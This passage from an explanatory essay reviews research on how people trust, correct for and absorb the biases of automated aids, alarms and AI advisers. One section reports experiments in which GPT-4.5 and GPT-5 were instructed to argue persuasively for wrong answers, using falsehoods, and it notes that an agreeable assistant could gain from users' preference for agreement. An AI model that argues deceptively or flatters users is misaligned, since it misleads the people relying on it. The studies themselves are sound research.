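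The operators' scores are better evidence about correction than their trust is. The score was the percentage of milk they pasteurized successfully. In the first replication it averaged 91 with the constant pump fault and 95 with the variable one, and in the second it averaged 84 with the constant fault and 90 with a sound pump. If operators had fully corrected for the extra 10 percent, the constant fault would not have lowered their scores. Many of them could not correct for it. In the first replication they left the pump on automatic 64 percent of the time, and in that mode the pump set its own flow rate.

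The display made the problem harder because different faults could produce the same reading. If an operator asks for 20 litres a second, a pump with the constant fault and an accurate display delivers 22 and shows 22, while a sound pump with a display that reads 10 percent too high delivers 20 and also shows 22. The operator should ask for less in the first case and leave the pump alone in the second, but she can tell the cases apart only by watching how fast the vat empties. In the first replication, trust was almost the same in these two plants, at 80 and 83, while the scores were 88 and 96. Operators seem to have judged the pump largely by its display, although with nine people some of the gap in scores may be due to chance.

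Lee's replications did not support Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops either. Muir and Moray had asked which of three judgements best predicted an operator's trust in a pump: predictability (whether she could predict its behaviour from moment to moment), dependability (whether she could count on it to do its job), or faith (whether she expected it to cope with future conditions). In their data faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, then predictability. In Lee's first replication dependability was the best predictor throughout, and in the second it was the best at every stage except the end of training, when faith was. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records the version Lee and colleagues published in 2021 as a failed replication.

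None of these experiments is large enough to establish an order of stages. The three judgements tend to rise and fall together, and separating them takes far more than nine people. The original operators also used the automatic pump only 12 percent of the time, so they had much more practice at controlling it by hand. People may still forgive a constant error more readily than a variable one, but results from this plant no longer give much support for this.

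### A robot that fails the same way each time

We can also learn little about correction from the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, in which repeated and varied failures had similar effects on trust. The robot arm either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a small triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it had picked something up. Each kind of failure always came at the same point in a puzzle, so someone who had seen the triangle misplaced twice could have been ready for it the third time. But the researchers collected ratings of the robot and did not measure whether people prepared for the failure. Only six people saw each kind of failure repeated.

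Whether the robot acknowledged its failures mattered more than whether they repeated. Each participant saw the robot respond to failures in three ways. In one, it carried on in silence. In another, it said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. In the third, it named the mistake, apologized and, after a bad grasp or a misplaced piece, corrected the mistake itself. For those two failures, people trusted the robot more after either kind of acknowledgement than after silence, and the vague acknowledgement worked about as well as the precise one. Acknowledging a freeze made no significant difference, perhaps because people took the pause for ordinary processing time.

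The precise message should help people learn the robot's faults much more than the vague one, though trust ratings would not show this. If the robot says nothing, users can fail to learn its faults at all, because they may blame themselves for its error and see no reason to correct it. One participant said of the misplaced piece that "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong".

There is some evidence that people can learn a robot's patterns. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite Benford and colleagues' study of professional dancers who worked with a robot that at first seemed unpredictable. The dancers gradually came to trust it as they became skilled at anticipating its patterns.

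### Alarms that err on one side

An alarm gives no number to subtract from, so correcting for its bias means treating its signals differently from its silences. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, gives the terms for this. If $H$ is the share of real problems that set off the alarm (hits) and $F$ is the share of normal cases that do (false alarms), then

$d' = Z(H) - Z(F)$

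$c = -\frac{1}{2}[Z(H) + Z(F)]$

$Z$ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the alarm separates real problems from normal cases. The threshold, $c$, is positive for an alarm that tends to miss real problems and negative for one that sounds easily.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used an aid for finding naval mines in sonar images that shows the difference between sensitivity and bias. At one setting it flagged 78 percent of the mines and 12 percent of the images without one. At the other it flagged 90 percent and 24 percent. It was right 83 percent of the time at both settings, and its sensitivity ($d'$) was about 2 at both, but its bias ($c$) went from 0.20 to −0.29. The second setting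 changes the error the user has to watch for from missed mines to false alarms, without making the aid a worse detector.

If an alarm never misses a problem but often gives false alarms, the user can ignore the gauges while it is silent and should check them when it sounds. If it never gives false alarms but sometimes misses a problem, the user should respond to every alarm at once and keep checking the gauges between alarms. Researchers on warning systems call responding to an alarm "compliance" and leaving the gauges alone while it is silent "reliance", a narrower sense of the word than usual.

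Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked pilots' eyes to see whether they adjusted in this way. After a practice mission, thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone on nine missions, searching for targets while watching gauges for ten system failures. Some had no alarm and some had a perfect one. Others had an alarm that gave three false alarms and missed one failure, or one that missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told these pilots which kind of error their alarm made more often, but not how often it erred.

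| Alarm | Time spent looking at the gauges (low workload) | Delay before looking at them (high workload) | Failures detected (high workload) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s after the failure | 92% |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 s after the alarm | 100% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 s after the alarm | 42% |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 4.0 s after the alarm | 58% |

Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures adjusted in the right direction both when it sounded and when it was silent. They looked at the gauges as quickly after an alarm as pilots with the perfect alarm did, and they watched the gauges more during silence. Pilots whose alarm tended to give false alarms were slow to look and then took about seven seconds longer to check whether the alarm was true. That was reasonable, but they could also have watched the gauges much less during silence, and they barely reduced their watching.

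Neither adjustment was enough. When the pilots were busy, both groups detected far fewer failures than pilots with no alarm. They knew which way the alarm erred but had too little attention left to act on it.

Dixon and Wickens found a similar split in two experiments with 32 and 24 people (*Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, 2006). When aids were unreliable, false alarms went along with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. These patterns take some experience to form. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, people in a simulated agricultural vehicle developed different patterns of reliance on a collision warning depending on the kind of error it made. Recent errors also lowered their trust in the warning and their estimates of its reliability.

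Everyone hears a false alarm, but a miss can pass unnoticed, which may be why researchers disagree about which does more damage. Knocton and colleagues write that false alarms are more harmful because they stand out more, whereas *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* cites research in which false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) removed the difference by making both errors equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones with an imperfect collision-avoidance aid. Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid tended to miss collisions or to give false alarms. But people complied more with alarms from the aid that tended to miss collisions, and relied more on the silence of the one that tended to give false alarms. This is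 the best evidence here that people correct for a one-sided error, but it shows only that they adjusted in the right direction, which is easier than adjusting by the right amount.

People may also adjust for errors that a machine doesn't make. In the master's thesis *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had people monitor two drones at once. An unreliable drone made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. Muir and Moray had found that distrust spread between functions of the same component but not to independent components. The drone result suggests that people can be less discriminating than Muir and Moray found when they have several things to watch.

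### When the user's own threshold moves

A person who works with an aid also has to set a threshold for how much evidence is enough. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether recommendations shift this threshold. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present, ten times with feedback and then ten times without. Some people worked alone. Others saw recommendations generated beforehand with GPT-4 and calibrated to be right 70 percent of the time. Another group could explore the evidence with the system's help but got no recommendation. The typical session took 35 minutes.

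Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone. Their threshold $c$ was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. Both groups' thresholds also fell from the first ten trials to the last ten. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people working alone. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling real themes from false ones but had no effect on their threshold.

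Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, since a comparison of accuracy would miss it. Whether it does harm depends on the task. People working alone had a threshold of about 1.16, meaning they rejected many themes that were present, so the recommendations moved users closer to an even balance between the two kinds of error. In forensic work, where a false match can implicate an innocent person, the same shift could be dangerous. The cause of the shift is also unclear. GPT-4's answers may have leaned toward "yes" and influenced users to do the same, or any recommendation may make people more willing to agree that something is there. Comparing recommendations that lean in opposite directions would help separate the two explanations.

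The mine-detection experiment allowed this kind of comparison because the same people used the aid at both settings. In one session, seventy adults examined 100 sonar images at each setting, without feedback on their answers. Knocton and colleagues told half of them the aid's false-alarm rate and whether it was high or low. Those who were not told became more willing to report a mine when the aid was set to report mines more readily (their threshold fell from 1.12 to 1.01). Those who were told hardly changed their threshold (1.12 to 1.09), and they also trusted the aid more.

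So a short statement about the aid's bias seems to have kept that bias out of people's own decisions, even without feedback. The video warnings in the cat-feeding experiment had little lasting effect, perhaps because they showed only that the robot could fail, not how often or in what way. Still, knowing the aid's false-alarm rate did not make people better at telling mines from other objects. Accuracy was 81 or 82 percent with the aid and 84 percent in a later block without it. The aid alone was right 83 percent of the time, so people gained nothing by combining its judgement with theirs.

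### When correction succeeds

People are most likely to correct for a repeated error when they can see its direction or somebody tells them. The correction also has to be worth making, and people need spare attention and some control over the final answer, which the busy pilots and the operators on automatic lacked.

*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) describes an experiment in which correcting for an alarm's errors wasn't worthwhile. Sixty students played a mining game in which they earned 3 minerals a second for keeping the mouse inside a moving box. They could earn another 100 by switching to a second window and responding when a cart there was full. An alarm signaled when to look. The researchers tested four alarms with the same sensitivity but different mixes of misses and false alarms. People answered about 97 percent of alarms with all four.

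If checking an alarm takes two seconds, it costs 6 minerals, so an alarm is worth answering if it is right more than 6 percent of the time. All four alarms were right far more often than that, so the students' behavior does not show a failure to learn. The game also gave no explicit notice of a miss, so students had little way to learn that they should look more often without an alarm.

When errors fall on certain kinds of case, the user also has to learn which kinds. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a mental model in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They write it as a function

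$m: x \to \{T, F\}$

which gives, for each input $x$, whether the person trusts the AI to get it right. For the worker beside the recycling robot, a perfect model gives F for clear plastic bottles and T for everything else. Real users build up a rougher version over many interactions, and Bansal and colleagues report that such models can greatly improve a team's performance.

Some formal work on repeated use leaves out this kind of learning. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) models three ways a person may change over time. She may agree with the algorithm more and more (automation bias), agree less and less as it makes mistakes (alert fatigue), or come to rely on it appropriately (calibrated reliance). In these models, the algorithm is equally likely to be right on every decision. This assumption is convenient for designing experiments,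 but it doesn't fit the recycling robot, whose errors all involve clear plastic.

A good mental model can also go out of date. Suppose an update enables the recycling robot to recognize clear plastic but makes it missort five drinks cans in every hundred items. The worker used to pull out all ten missorted bottles. She keeps looking for bottles and misses the cans, so five errors now get through where none did before, even though the robot makes half as many. Bansal and colleagues therefore argue that developers should keep updates compatible with what users have learned to expect. Otherwise the worker has to learn the robot's errors again, and she has no particular reason to start checking the cans.

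## Why people keep following a wrong adviser when nobody tells them the answer

People who learned to correct for a machine's errors mostly either saw the right answer after each trial or heard from an experimenter which way the machine was biased. Outside experiments, people often get advice without either kind of information. Someone who asks an AI system whether two medicines are safe to take together usually doesn't know the answer, and often nobody tells her afterwards whether the system was right.

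A person who is never told the right answer can still compare the advice with her own opinion, notice whether the adviser contradicts itself, and judge how confident it sounds. These are poor checks on a systematic bias. A robot that always sorts clear plastic with the glass is consistent, and it may sound just as confident about plastic as about other materials. Her own opinion helps only if she wouldn't make the same mistake.

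The adviser's record is much more useful, even if it is terrible. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions and is right a fraction $r$ of the time. Following it makes a person right $r$ of the time, and doing the opposite makes her right $1-r$ of the time. Someone who knows the record can therefore be right

$\max(r,\ 1-r)$

of the time. This comes to 100 percent for an adviser who is always right and also for one who is always wrong. The worthless adviser is the one who is right half the time. (With four possible answers, an adviser who is always wrong rules out only one of them.) But someone who doesn't know the record and simply follows the advice will be right every time with one of these advisers and never with another.

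### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell such advisers apart. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard, and students got 49 percent right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for just over a minute on average, and answered them again.

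The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model no longer in service. The researchers assigned it an answer to each question and told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. Students knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer four times, twice or never, depending on the student's group. Students saw the correct answer after each of these conversations, so they could see the adviser's record. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the student's answer, whatever its record, which made it right for about half the students and wrong for the rest. The researchers counted how many students switched to the adviser's side.

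On the fifth question, 95 percent of students switched to the adviser's answer if its first four answers had been right, and 61 percent still switched if all four had been wrong. The students in the second group had just learned four times that the adviser was wrong, and at the end they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Part of the reason they switched is that each student felt very unsure about their fifth question. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance.

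The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. This time the adviser's record made no difference, and about nine in ten students in every group switched.

Because these two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. To make the adviser's job harder, the fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Only about 3 percent of students would have switched by chance. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer.

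The table shows how many people ended up agreeing with the adviser on the fifth question. It includes a fourth experiment, which compared an AI adviser with human advisers.

| Experiment | Adviser right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, unsure students | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, unsure students | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, confident students | 67% | n/a | 21% |
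| 3: no feedback, confident students | 38% | n/a | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint with feedback | 25% | n/a | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint without feedback | 19% | n/a | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5, feedback, confident adults | 90% | 55% | n/a |
| 4: human adviser, feedback, confident adults | 51% | 45% | n/a |

When people got no feedback in the third experiment, an adviser who had been wrong every time did at least as well as one who had been right every time (48 versus 38 percent). The difference was not significant, so we should conclude that people didn't distinguish between the two advisers, not that they preferred the bad one.

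Feedback could also mislead students. When it showed that an adviser had a perfect record, the adviser talked 67 percent of them out of a correct answer, compared with 38 percent when they had no way of knowing its record. This matters when a machine is right about most things but wrong about one. Each time the worker at the recycling plant learns that the robot sorted a can correctly, she has more reason to trust it about the next clear bottle.

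Students without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. But students who had resisted it earlier were no more sceptical on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. At the end of the second experiment, students correctly rated the adviser with the perfect record as wrong less often than the other two, although they had just followed all three equally.

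People also couldn't tell from feedback why the adviser was wrong. After four wrong answers in the first experiment, students thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). An adviser that makes honest mistakes may well be right about the next question, but one instructed to mislead will probably be wrong again, so it makes sense to do the opposite of what it recommends.

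### Human advisers and the limits of the experiments

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults recruited online got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, with feedback throughout. Nobody told them which adviser they had, but 94 percent of those talking to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Across all the conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83 percent of the time and with the human adviser 65 percent.

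When GPT-5 disagreed with people on the first question, 83 percent switched to its answer, compared with 50 percent when the adviser was human. This left little room for trust to grow, and Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI systems starts high and is lost rather than gained.

A perfect record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped the human advisers, possibly because the humans had to defend answers they didn't understand. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, and one claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. People who later learned that such an adviser had been right may not have given the adviser much credit.

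These results all come from single sessions with no payment for correct answers, and the results without feedback come only from students at one American university. An adviser instructed to argue for a wrong answer also differs from an ordinary assistant, which is right about most things and errs by accident. Such an assistant might hedge when it is unsure, which would give users a clue, but an adviser instructed to mislead can give clues too. Across the four experiments, the AI advisers gave up in 11 percent of the conversations in which they were defending a false answer against someone who disagreed. All of those conversations were with GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, even on questions where GPT-4.5 sometimes did, so users may find it harder to spot false answers from newer models this way.

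### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

The students' failure to learn without feedback was surprising because studies of human advisers had found that people can do so. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinions and form a view of an adviser quickly. Advisers also seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one. Jones and colleagues describe one of the study's tasks, in which people guessed the dates of historical events and saw an adviser's estimate and range. People can recognize a poor adviser without feedback when the adviser gives a range of a thousand years or dates the US Constitution to 1450, but they can tell much less from an adviser's choice between two answers.

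How often an adviser agrees with the user is another clue. Suppose the user is right a fraction $a$ of the time on two-option questions, the adviser is right a fraction $b$ of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) uses this formula to show why agreement can stand in for accuracy. A user who is right 70 percent of the time will agree on 62 percent of questions with an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time, and on 54 percent with one who is right 60 percent of the time. If she treats agreement as a measure of accuracy, she will underrate both advisers but rank them correctly.

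The 20-point difference in accuracy becomes an 8-point difference in agreement. In general, the difference in accuracy is multiplied by $2a-1$, which is 0.4 for this user. For a user who is right half the time, this factor is zero, so she agrees with any adviser, good or bad, on half the questions.

Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots, in 500 trials with four virtual advisers. The researchers kept the task at a difficulty where people were right about 70 percent of the time. Two advisers were right on 80 percent of trials and two on 60 percent. People rated the more accurate advisers as more competent and changed their answers more in response to them. Getting feedback made no significant difference to either result.

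This helps to explain why the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did so badly. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each student had been right about two and wrong about two, and the adviser agreed with two of the student's answers however accurate it was. Students therefore couldn't judge the adviser by how often it agreed with them. Their confidence didn't help either, because they had been very sure of their wrong answers too. People who know something about a subject should do better, as long as their errors are independent of the adviser's. But people tend to ask about the things they know least about, so they may not often know enough.

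When the user and the adviser share a bias, their agreement is misleading. Suppose the worker at the recycling plant also mistakes clear plastic for glass, perhaps because she learned to from the robot. Of a hundred items, ten are clear plastic, and she and the robot get all ten wrong and the rest right. They agree on every item, so the robot looks perfect to her. A robot that sorted all hundred correctly would disagree with her on ten, so she would think it was worse.

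Pescetelli and Yeung created this situation in a second experiment, with another 46 people. Two of the advisers agreed equally often with people who were right. When people were wrong, one of these advisers agreed about five times in six, while the other disagreed about five times in six. The one who usually disagreed with errors was right 80 percent of the time overall, and the other 60 percent. Without feedback, people gave higher competence ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often. Accuracy had no significant effect on the ratings, though it had a small effect on how far people followed the advice. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings most, but agreement still raised them somewhat.

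The researchers think people give an adviser's agreement more weight when they are surer of their own answer. Someone who is certain will conclude that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, but she learns little from disagreement on a question she finds hard. In a third experiment, with 48 people, three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often, but one agreed mostly when people were already confident, as an adviser with the same biases would. Without feedback, people rated this adviser highest, although its lead was significant over only one of the other two. With feedback, they rated it lowest, presumably because it mostly confirmed what they already thought.

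These advisers were voices and pictures on a screen that participants could take for people. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found a similar effect with machine-learning models in three randomized experiments. When people didn't know how well a model performed, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This changed once they learned how well the model did overall.

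People may also seek out advisers who agree with them. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine online experiments, lasting about 17 to 39 minutes on average, in which people tried two advisers and then chose between them. In a task about historical dates, people without feedback chose the adviser who agreed with them more often 63 percent of the time. People with feedback chose that adviser 52 percent of the time, but the difference between the two groups was not significant.

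When people chose between an accurate adviser and a merely agreeable one, those who got feedback picked the accurate one 83 percent of the time. Without feedback, choices averaged almost exactly half and half, with some people consistently choosing the accurate adviser and others the agreeable one. Jaquiery and Yeung had expected people without feedback to prefer the agreeable adviser and call the result somewhat reassuring, but these people still chose the accurate adviser much less often than those who got feedback. An assistant that tends to agree with everyone could benefit from some people's preference for agreement, even if it didn't share their biases to begin with.

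The formula also explains one of their weaker results. In the dates task, people without feedback showed no preference for an adviser who was right 80 percent of the time over one who was right 59 percent of the time. Because these people were right only 59 percent of the time themselves, the 21-point difference in accuracy meant they agreed with the better adviser only about 4 points more often, which nobody could reliably notice in 15 questions with each adviser.

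### When feedback doesn't move people

Even when people see the right answers, they may not revise their opinion of an AI. *The Belief Update Gate* reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 trials with AI help, ten each on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After every trial they learned whether the AI had been right and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67 percent of cases their rating did not change.

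The analysis compares these reports with the tally model of trust, counting successes and failures equally. Under this model, someone who starts at 70 percent, as if she had already seen seven successes in ten trials, drops to 7/11, or about 64 percent, after one wrong answer. On average, people's reports moved about half as far as the model predicts (a slope of 0.494, where 1 is a perfect match). Among the reports that moved, the slope was 0.949.

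In most trials the reported belief did not move, and in the rest it moved about as far as it should. The average is therefore misleading, because it suggests that everyone learns at half speed. The slope of 0.949 needs some caution, since leaving out every case of no movement is bound to raise it. Slow learners need more feedback, but people who ignore most feedback may need it in another form, and the paper suggests trying summaries of the AI's performance so far.

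People may report the same number even when their expectation has changed. Someone whose expectation falls from 70 to 68 may not bother to move the slider, and others may round to the nearest ten or get tired of answering. The data can't separate these cases from real inertia, but there is some sign of real inertia in the people who never changed a report in all 30 trials. Their average error was 29.5 points at both the start and end of a task, while everyone else's fell from 30.5 to 21.1. The feedback they saw differed from their expectations by about as much as it did for everyone else. Neither people's knowledge of AI nor their general tendency to trust automation predicted whose reports would stay the same.

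### Where feedback is missing

In the experiments with feedback, the correct answer appeared at once and people had no reason to doubt it. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback is rare in everyday use. It may take years to find out whether advice about money, diet or a career was right. A failed job application or business decision has many possible causes, so it's hard to know whether the assistant's advice was one of them. Many questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend never get a definite answer.

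Sometimes people get feedback on only some of their decisions. An employer who uses a biased program to screen applicants learns how the people she hired perform, but never how the people she rejected would have performed. If the program marks down good applicants from one group, her records will contain almost no sign of it. Feedback on AI-written code is also incomplete. Users notice immediately when a program crashes, but one with a security hole may run without trouble for years.

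When people can check only some of an adviser's answers, a few checks can reveal a bias if they are on the right cases. Suppose the worker at the recycling plant can have ten of every hundred items tested. If she picks them at random, there is about a 35 percent chance that none of them is a clear bottle ($0.9^{10}$). If one of them is, she sees one error in ten, which is also what she would expect from a robot whose errors were scattered. If she instead tests two clear bottles and the robot got both wrong, she has strong evidence of a bias, because a robot that was right nine times in ten on every kind of item would do that only once in a hundred pairs. But she would need to suspect clear bottles before choosing to test them, and she has no reason to suspect them if she makes the same mistake herself.

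## How users take on a machine's bias and keep it afterwards

People seem to learn a machine's bias, often while knowing that the machine makes errors. For example, a worker who makes the same mistake as her robot may have learned it from the robot. The evidence comes from single-session experiments, which researchers have run since about 2023.

### Copying an answer and learning a bias

When a recycling robot puts a clear bottle in with the glass and a worker leaves it there, she has copied the robot's answer but may have learned nothing from it.

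In a résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people worked with simulated AI systems that preferred applicants of a particular race. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that they followed the recommendations of even a moderately biased system up to 90 percent of the time. People without AI help chose applicants from the different groups at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The 90 percent figure does not measure whether people who had used a biased system would still favour the same group the next time they screened résumés alone.

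To separate learning from copying, researchers can ask for a person's judgement before the machine gives its answer, or they can take the machine away. Either way there is no answer to copy. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* turns the second test into a formula. If $\bar{Y}_t$ is the average outcome of the decisions people make at time $t$, then the lasting effect of the machine is

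$\lambda_t = \bar{Y}_t(\text{aided before } t, \text{ alone at } t) - \bar{Y}_t(\text{never aided})$

The paper calls this the skilling effect. If a higher outcome is better, a negative value means that people do worse after losing the machine than if they had never had it. The second term matters because people also improve with practice and get worse when tired, so comparing them only with their earlier selves could mislead. Researchers seldom measure this. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance in the paper's review, only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated exposure.

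The shift in thresholds that Benk and Miller found could be copying, learning or both, because they never took the recommendations away.

### Sad faces

The best-known experiments that use the first test are in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) and had 1,401 participants in total. The main experiment had three stages, each with new people.

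In the first stage, 50 people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder. They answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, and most of this small bias came from the first block of trials.

Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65 percent of them as more sad, exaggerating the bias in its training data. They suspected that noise in the answers was responsible, since people had been right only 63 percent of the time. To check, they trained the network on two artificial sets of labels, each with 53 percent labeled "more sad." When the labels were otherwise correct, the network ended up with a bias of 3 percentage points. When the labels were random, it classified every array as more sad. Similarly, someone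 betting on a coin that lands heads 53 percent of the time, who can't predict individual tosses, does best by always betting on heads. A network that learns little from the faces can likewise improve its score by choosing the more common label more often.

In the third stage, 50 new people first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9 percent of them more sad. They then judged another 300 arrays in six blocks. For each array, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. When the network disagreed with them, they copied its answer 33 percent of the time. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, also shifted. They called 50.7 percent of the arrays more sad in the first block and 61.4 percent in the sixth, which is evidence of learning.

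To test whether people would bias each other in the same way, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with a chain of human participants. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays, calling 54.8 percent of them more sad. Another 50 people were shown those answers as their partner's, and their own judgements did not drift. Two more groups of 50 were misled about who their partner was.

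| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block | Changed their answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| Network | person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | person | no significant drift (average 51.5%) | no significant drift | 11% |

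The drift was about eleven points when the network's answers were labeled as coming from an AI. It was about five points when people thought the network's answers came from a person, and similar when they saw human answers that they thought came from an AI. So human bias can also spread this way if people believe it comes from a machine.

Glickman and Sharot suggest that the machine has more influence because its answers are less noisy than people's, which makes its bias easier to learn, and because people may think an AI is better at the task. If participants did think so, they overestimated this network, which was right about 66 percent of the time, barely more often than the people whose answers it was trained on.

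### A simple rule that produces the drift

A standard idea in the psychology of learning is that people correct a fraction of the gap between what they expected and what they observed. The following version is only an illustration, and is simpler than the learning model that Glickman and Sharot fitted. Let $B_k$ be the percentage of arrays that a person calls more sad in block $k$, and $M$ the percentage that her partner does. Then

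$B_{k+1} = B_k + \alpha(M - B_k)$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is how much of the gap she closes in each block. If she starts at 50.7, the network's figure is 65.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.23, the rule gives 54.1, 56.7, 58.7, 60.2 and 61.4 for the next five blocks. I chose 0.23 to match the last figure, so the match there proves nothing.

The average over all six blocks is a slightly better check. The rule gives 57.0, and the actual average was 56.3. But a straight line from 50.7 to 61.4 averages 56.1, so we can't tell from these figures whether the drift would have levelled off.

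The rule does make some other results easier to understand. When people thought the network was a person, they drifted as if $\alpha$ were only about 0.075, so beliefs about the source could work by changing how fast people learn. A partner whose errors scatter in all directions should cause no drift, because their effects cancel. If the machine is accurate, $M$ is the right answer and the same rule makes the person more accurate. A user who never sees the right answer can't easily learn from the machine's accurate answers while ignoring its biased ones, because in both cases she sees only that it disagrees with her.

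### Moving dots

Glickman and Sharot tested this in a task where people had no bias to begin with. They showed 120 people a cloud of 100 moving dots for one second and asked what percentage moved from left to right. After 30 trials alone, each person completed 30 trials with each of three algorithms, in varying order. One was always right. Another guessed too high by 0 to 49 percentage points, averaging 25. The third made errors of about the same size, but in both directions.

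On each trial, people gave their own estimate and then decided how much weight to give the algorithm in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's estimate only after that, so they had to judge the algorithm by its past answers.

| | Average bias (points) | Average size of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.3 | 13.5 |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.7 | 14.7 |
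| With the noisy algorithm | 1.2 | 14.4 |

People's own estimates became more biased with the biased algorithm, but not significantly with the other two. Their estimates became more accurate with the accurate algorithm. The learned bias was small, about 2 points compared with the algorithm's 25. In a follow-up, another 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias rose by 5 points on average and kept growing from block to block.

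The biased algorithm did not make people's errors noticeably larger. This isn't surprising, because average squared error is the sum of squared bias and squared noise, so a small bias adds little. If a person's estimates have noise of 15 points, adding a bias of 2 raises the typical error only from 15 to about 15.1, too little to notice when checking that person's accuracy. But over many decisions, the bias remains after the noise averages out. If thousands of people use the same algorithm, it also biases them all in the same direction, so the effects add up.

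### People don't notice the influence

After the dot task, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them. They rated the accurate one highest, and their ratings of the biased and noisy ones did not differ significantly, although only the biased one had pushed their estimates in a consistent direction.

Glickman and Sharot also argue that the biased algorithm influenced people just as much as the accurate one did. This is harder to establish because it requires comparing an increase in bias with a decrease in error. One of their two methods divides each change by its starting value, which is unreliable when the starting bias is close to zero. The other puts both changes on a standardized scale, but they are still different kinds of change. The comparison between the biased and noisy algorithms is simpler and supports the point well enough. People may also have taken "influence"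 to mean how much they had chosen to rely on an algorithm, in which case their ratings could have been correct.

People who don't know that their judgement has shifted have no reason to correct it. They also can't report the shift, so asking users whether a machine has biased them is a poor way to find out.

### Pictures of financial managers

The last main experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of financial managers, and 85 percent of the images showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44 percent of financial managers.

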